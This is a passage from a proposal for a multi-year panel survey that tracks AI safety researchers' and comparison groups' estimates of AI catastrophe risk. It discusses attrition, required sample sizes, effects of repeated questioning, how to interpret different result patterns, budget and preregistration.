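| Worried | Worried | 126 | 39 |
| Worried | Not worried | 14 | 21 |
| Not worried | Worried | 42 | 13 |
| Not worried | Not worried | 58 | 87 |

About 76% of the people who are worried now answered again, compared with 40% of those who aren't, whatever they said at first.

The assumption is doubtful in AI safety. Someone who was worried and then stopped worrying may leave in disappointment, while someone who was never worried may be happy to stay. If so, whether people leave depends on the combination of their earlier and later answers. Without the assumption, the number of originally worried people who stopped worrying could be anywhere from 22 to 74.

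Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, tested the method on simulated data. It recovered the true coefficient linking first and second answers, 0.7, when the assumption held, but gave an estimate of 0.99 when the assumption failed. They suggest repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values for the missing effect to see whether the conclusion holds.

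They also warn that the fresh sample may have its own gaps. If held-back applicants who have lost interest ignore the invitation, the researchers will overestimate how worried the missing people are. The fresh sample also needs to be fairly large. With only 100 people, the 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the worried share of the missing people could be anywhere from 8% to 57%.

### How many people the study needs

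Solving the earlier rule of thumb for n gives the number of people a study needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a given size.

A shift of 0.3 in log-odds is a reasonable target. It multiplies the odds by 1.35, which takes a person from 15% to about 19%. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, so that about a third of people move, in either direction, by more than the distance from 5% to 12.5% in log-odds. The study then needs (2.8 × 1.0 / 0.3)², or about 87 people who answer twice.

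Two separate cross-sections would need many more people than the panel, because the differences between individuals don't cancel out. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, each survey needs 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.3)², or about 392 people. The panel's advantage depends on people answering fairly consistently. The standard deviations assumed for answers and for changes in answers imply a correlation of about 0.78 between a person's answers. If the correlation were only 0.5, the panel would need 196 people, and researchers could see this early from the repeated baseline.

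The study's design should also allow for losing half the participants. Among the published panels that Alrababah and colleagues list, an American online panel kept 54% of its participants after two years, a Brazilian panel kept 50% after two years, and a German online panel kept 44% after 15 months.

| Comparison | People needed at the end | People to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one group | 87 | 174 |
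| Change in one group against another | 174 per group | 348 per group |
| Lottery winners against losers, with 90% and 30% attending | 484 per group | 968 per group |

The second row matters most, since a rise among entrants means little without a comparison group. Comparing the changes in two groups doubles the number of people needed in each, because both changes are noisy. The lottery needs even more people because some losers find a place elsewhere, so an effect of 0.3 from attending would produce only a 0.18 difference between winners and losers.

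These are large numbers for a small field. One count in September 2025 put AI safety at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. It counted only organisations with a recognised focus on AI safety. Some readers said it missed many university researchers, and others that it included too many staff of broader institutes. If the figure is roughly right, each cross-section would have to reach over a third of the field. (Surveying such a large share of a small population does reduce the error, so about 290 people might be enough to estimate the field's own average.)

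Enrolling 348 entrants is possible but could take about three years, even if half of all newcomers agreed to take part. The same author had estimated 400 workers in 2022, so the field grew by roughly 230 a year, though the later count also used better data. Recruiting from courses would be faster, but some participants never take a job in the field. The lottery could realistically detect only an effect of about 0.5 in log-odds, such as a rise from 15% to 22.5%, unless many programmes combined their applicants.

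### Effects of repeated questioning

Asking people for their p(doom) six times could change it. Pew Research Center (2021) gives the example of asking people whether they approve of the Speaker of the House, which may lead those who don't know who she is to look her up and form an opinion. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher who has never thought about extinction might read about it after the first survey and no longer represent researchers who weren't surveyed.

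Most studies have found modest effects of repeated questioning. In its American panel, Pew Research Center found no evidence that repeated questioning had biased its estimates of party loyalty, news consumption or voting, but the questioning did slightly increase voter registration. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found that new respondents said "don't know" more often than experienced ones, but found no systematic difference in the opinions people gave. However, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that repeated questioning changed the answers to at least some questions.

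The most worrying result for this study comes from *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024), which compared Australians' answers over four waves. The answers were about as likely to become less consistent as more consistent, but they became slightly more socially desirable. If the same happened with p(doom), safety researchers might report higher numbers over time and sceptical researchers lower ones, because those are the respectable answers among their colleagues. The gap between the two groups' reported estimates would then widen even if nobody had changed their mind.

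The held-back groups can help detect such effects, and the study should hold back some machine-learning researchers too. But a difference between the panel and the fresh sample might come from repeated questioning or from dropout. One way to separate the two is to compare people answering for the second time with first-time respondents who answer again the next year, so that both groups consist of people willing to come back. This takes at least three waves, as did the comparisons by Halpern-Manners and colleagues.

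### What each pattern of results would mean

In the invented results below, current members average 25% and outsiders started at 5%.

| Pattern | Invented result | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High baseline, flat paths | Entrants go from 24% to 25%. Outsiders stay at 5%. | Selection at entry |
| Average baseline, rising paths | Entrants go from 6% to 25%. Rejected applicants go from 6% to 7%. | Within-person change after joining |
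| Rising paths everywhere | Entrants go from 15% to 25%. Outsiders go from 5% to 9%. | Period effect on top of selection at entry |
| Low-estimate members leave first | Those who leave averaged 9% at application. Those who stay averaged 24% then and 25% now. | Selective exit |

Reading about AI before applying could also produce the first pattern, so the study should ask applicants how long they have followed the subject. Flat paths would not be surprising, because Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found that settled dispositions fitted the results for 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey better than active updating did. AI risk might be different, because the evidence changes much faster than it does for most topics in such surveys.

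In the third row, both groups' estimates rose by about 0.64 in log-odds, so joining the field had no visible effect, even though entrants' estimates rose by more percentage points. Repeated questioning could produce the same pattern, since both groups answered the same surveys. If the held-back researchers also average 9% when first asked, news about AI is the better explanation. If they average 5%, repeated questioning probably raised the panel's answers.

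In the fourth row, if 348 people enrolled and 70 left the field, the study could detect a difference of about 0.56 in log-odds between leavers' and stayers' baseline estimates. The difference between 9% and 24% is about twice that in log-odds. The researchers should also check whether leavers' estimates had fallen before they left.

Real results will probably combine several rows, such as a baseline of 15%, a small rise and a few sceptical leavers.

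### Cost, independence and the analysis plan

The study would start with 1,225 people: 350 admitted applicants, 350 rejected applicants, 350 machine-learning researchers and 175 current staff. Paying each person $50 for each of the five main surveys would cost at most about $306,000. At LEAP's rate of about $167 per survey, it would cost about $1 million, but LEAP's surveys are longer and ask for written explanations. If a coordinator, a part-time statistician and a custodian cost $200,000 a year, five years would add another $1 million. The total would be $1.3 million to $2 million, comparable to LEAP's two-year grant of about $1.1 million.

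The study should pay all participants the same amount. In an American election poll that Deng and colleagues analysed, 65% of the panel said in October 2008 that they had given the candidates a lot of thought, against 72% of a fresh sample. The panel seemed to have lost its most interested members, the opposite of what researchers usually expect. One possible reason is that the organisers had paid extra to people who were slow to respond, many of whom were less interested in politics.

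The organisation running the study should have no stake in the result. Safety groups might prefer to find that studying the problem makes people worried, while AI companies might prefer to find that the field attracts people who are already anxious. A university survey centre that does no AI safety work would be a good choice. A general science funder would be the best source of money, though a mix of funders with opposing interests might also be acceptable.

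The researchers should publish their analysis plan before the first follow-up. Two wordings, two scales (log-odds and percentage points), two comparison groups and two definitions of leaving the field already allow 16 analyses. If these were independent and nothing had really changed, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them gave a result significant at the 5% level. The real chance is lower because the analyses overlap, but it's still far too high. The plan should therefore specify one main analysis, define what counts as joining and leaving, and state the range of assumptions about missing people that the researchers will test.

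A prominent sceptic and a prominent safety researcher could both sign the plan and write down the result each expects. This would make it harder for either to decide afterwards that the study had asked the wrong question.
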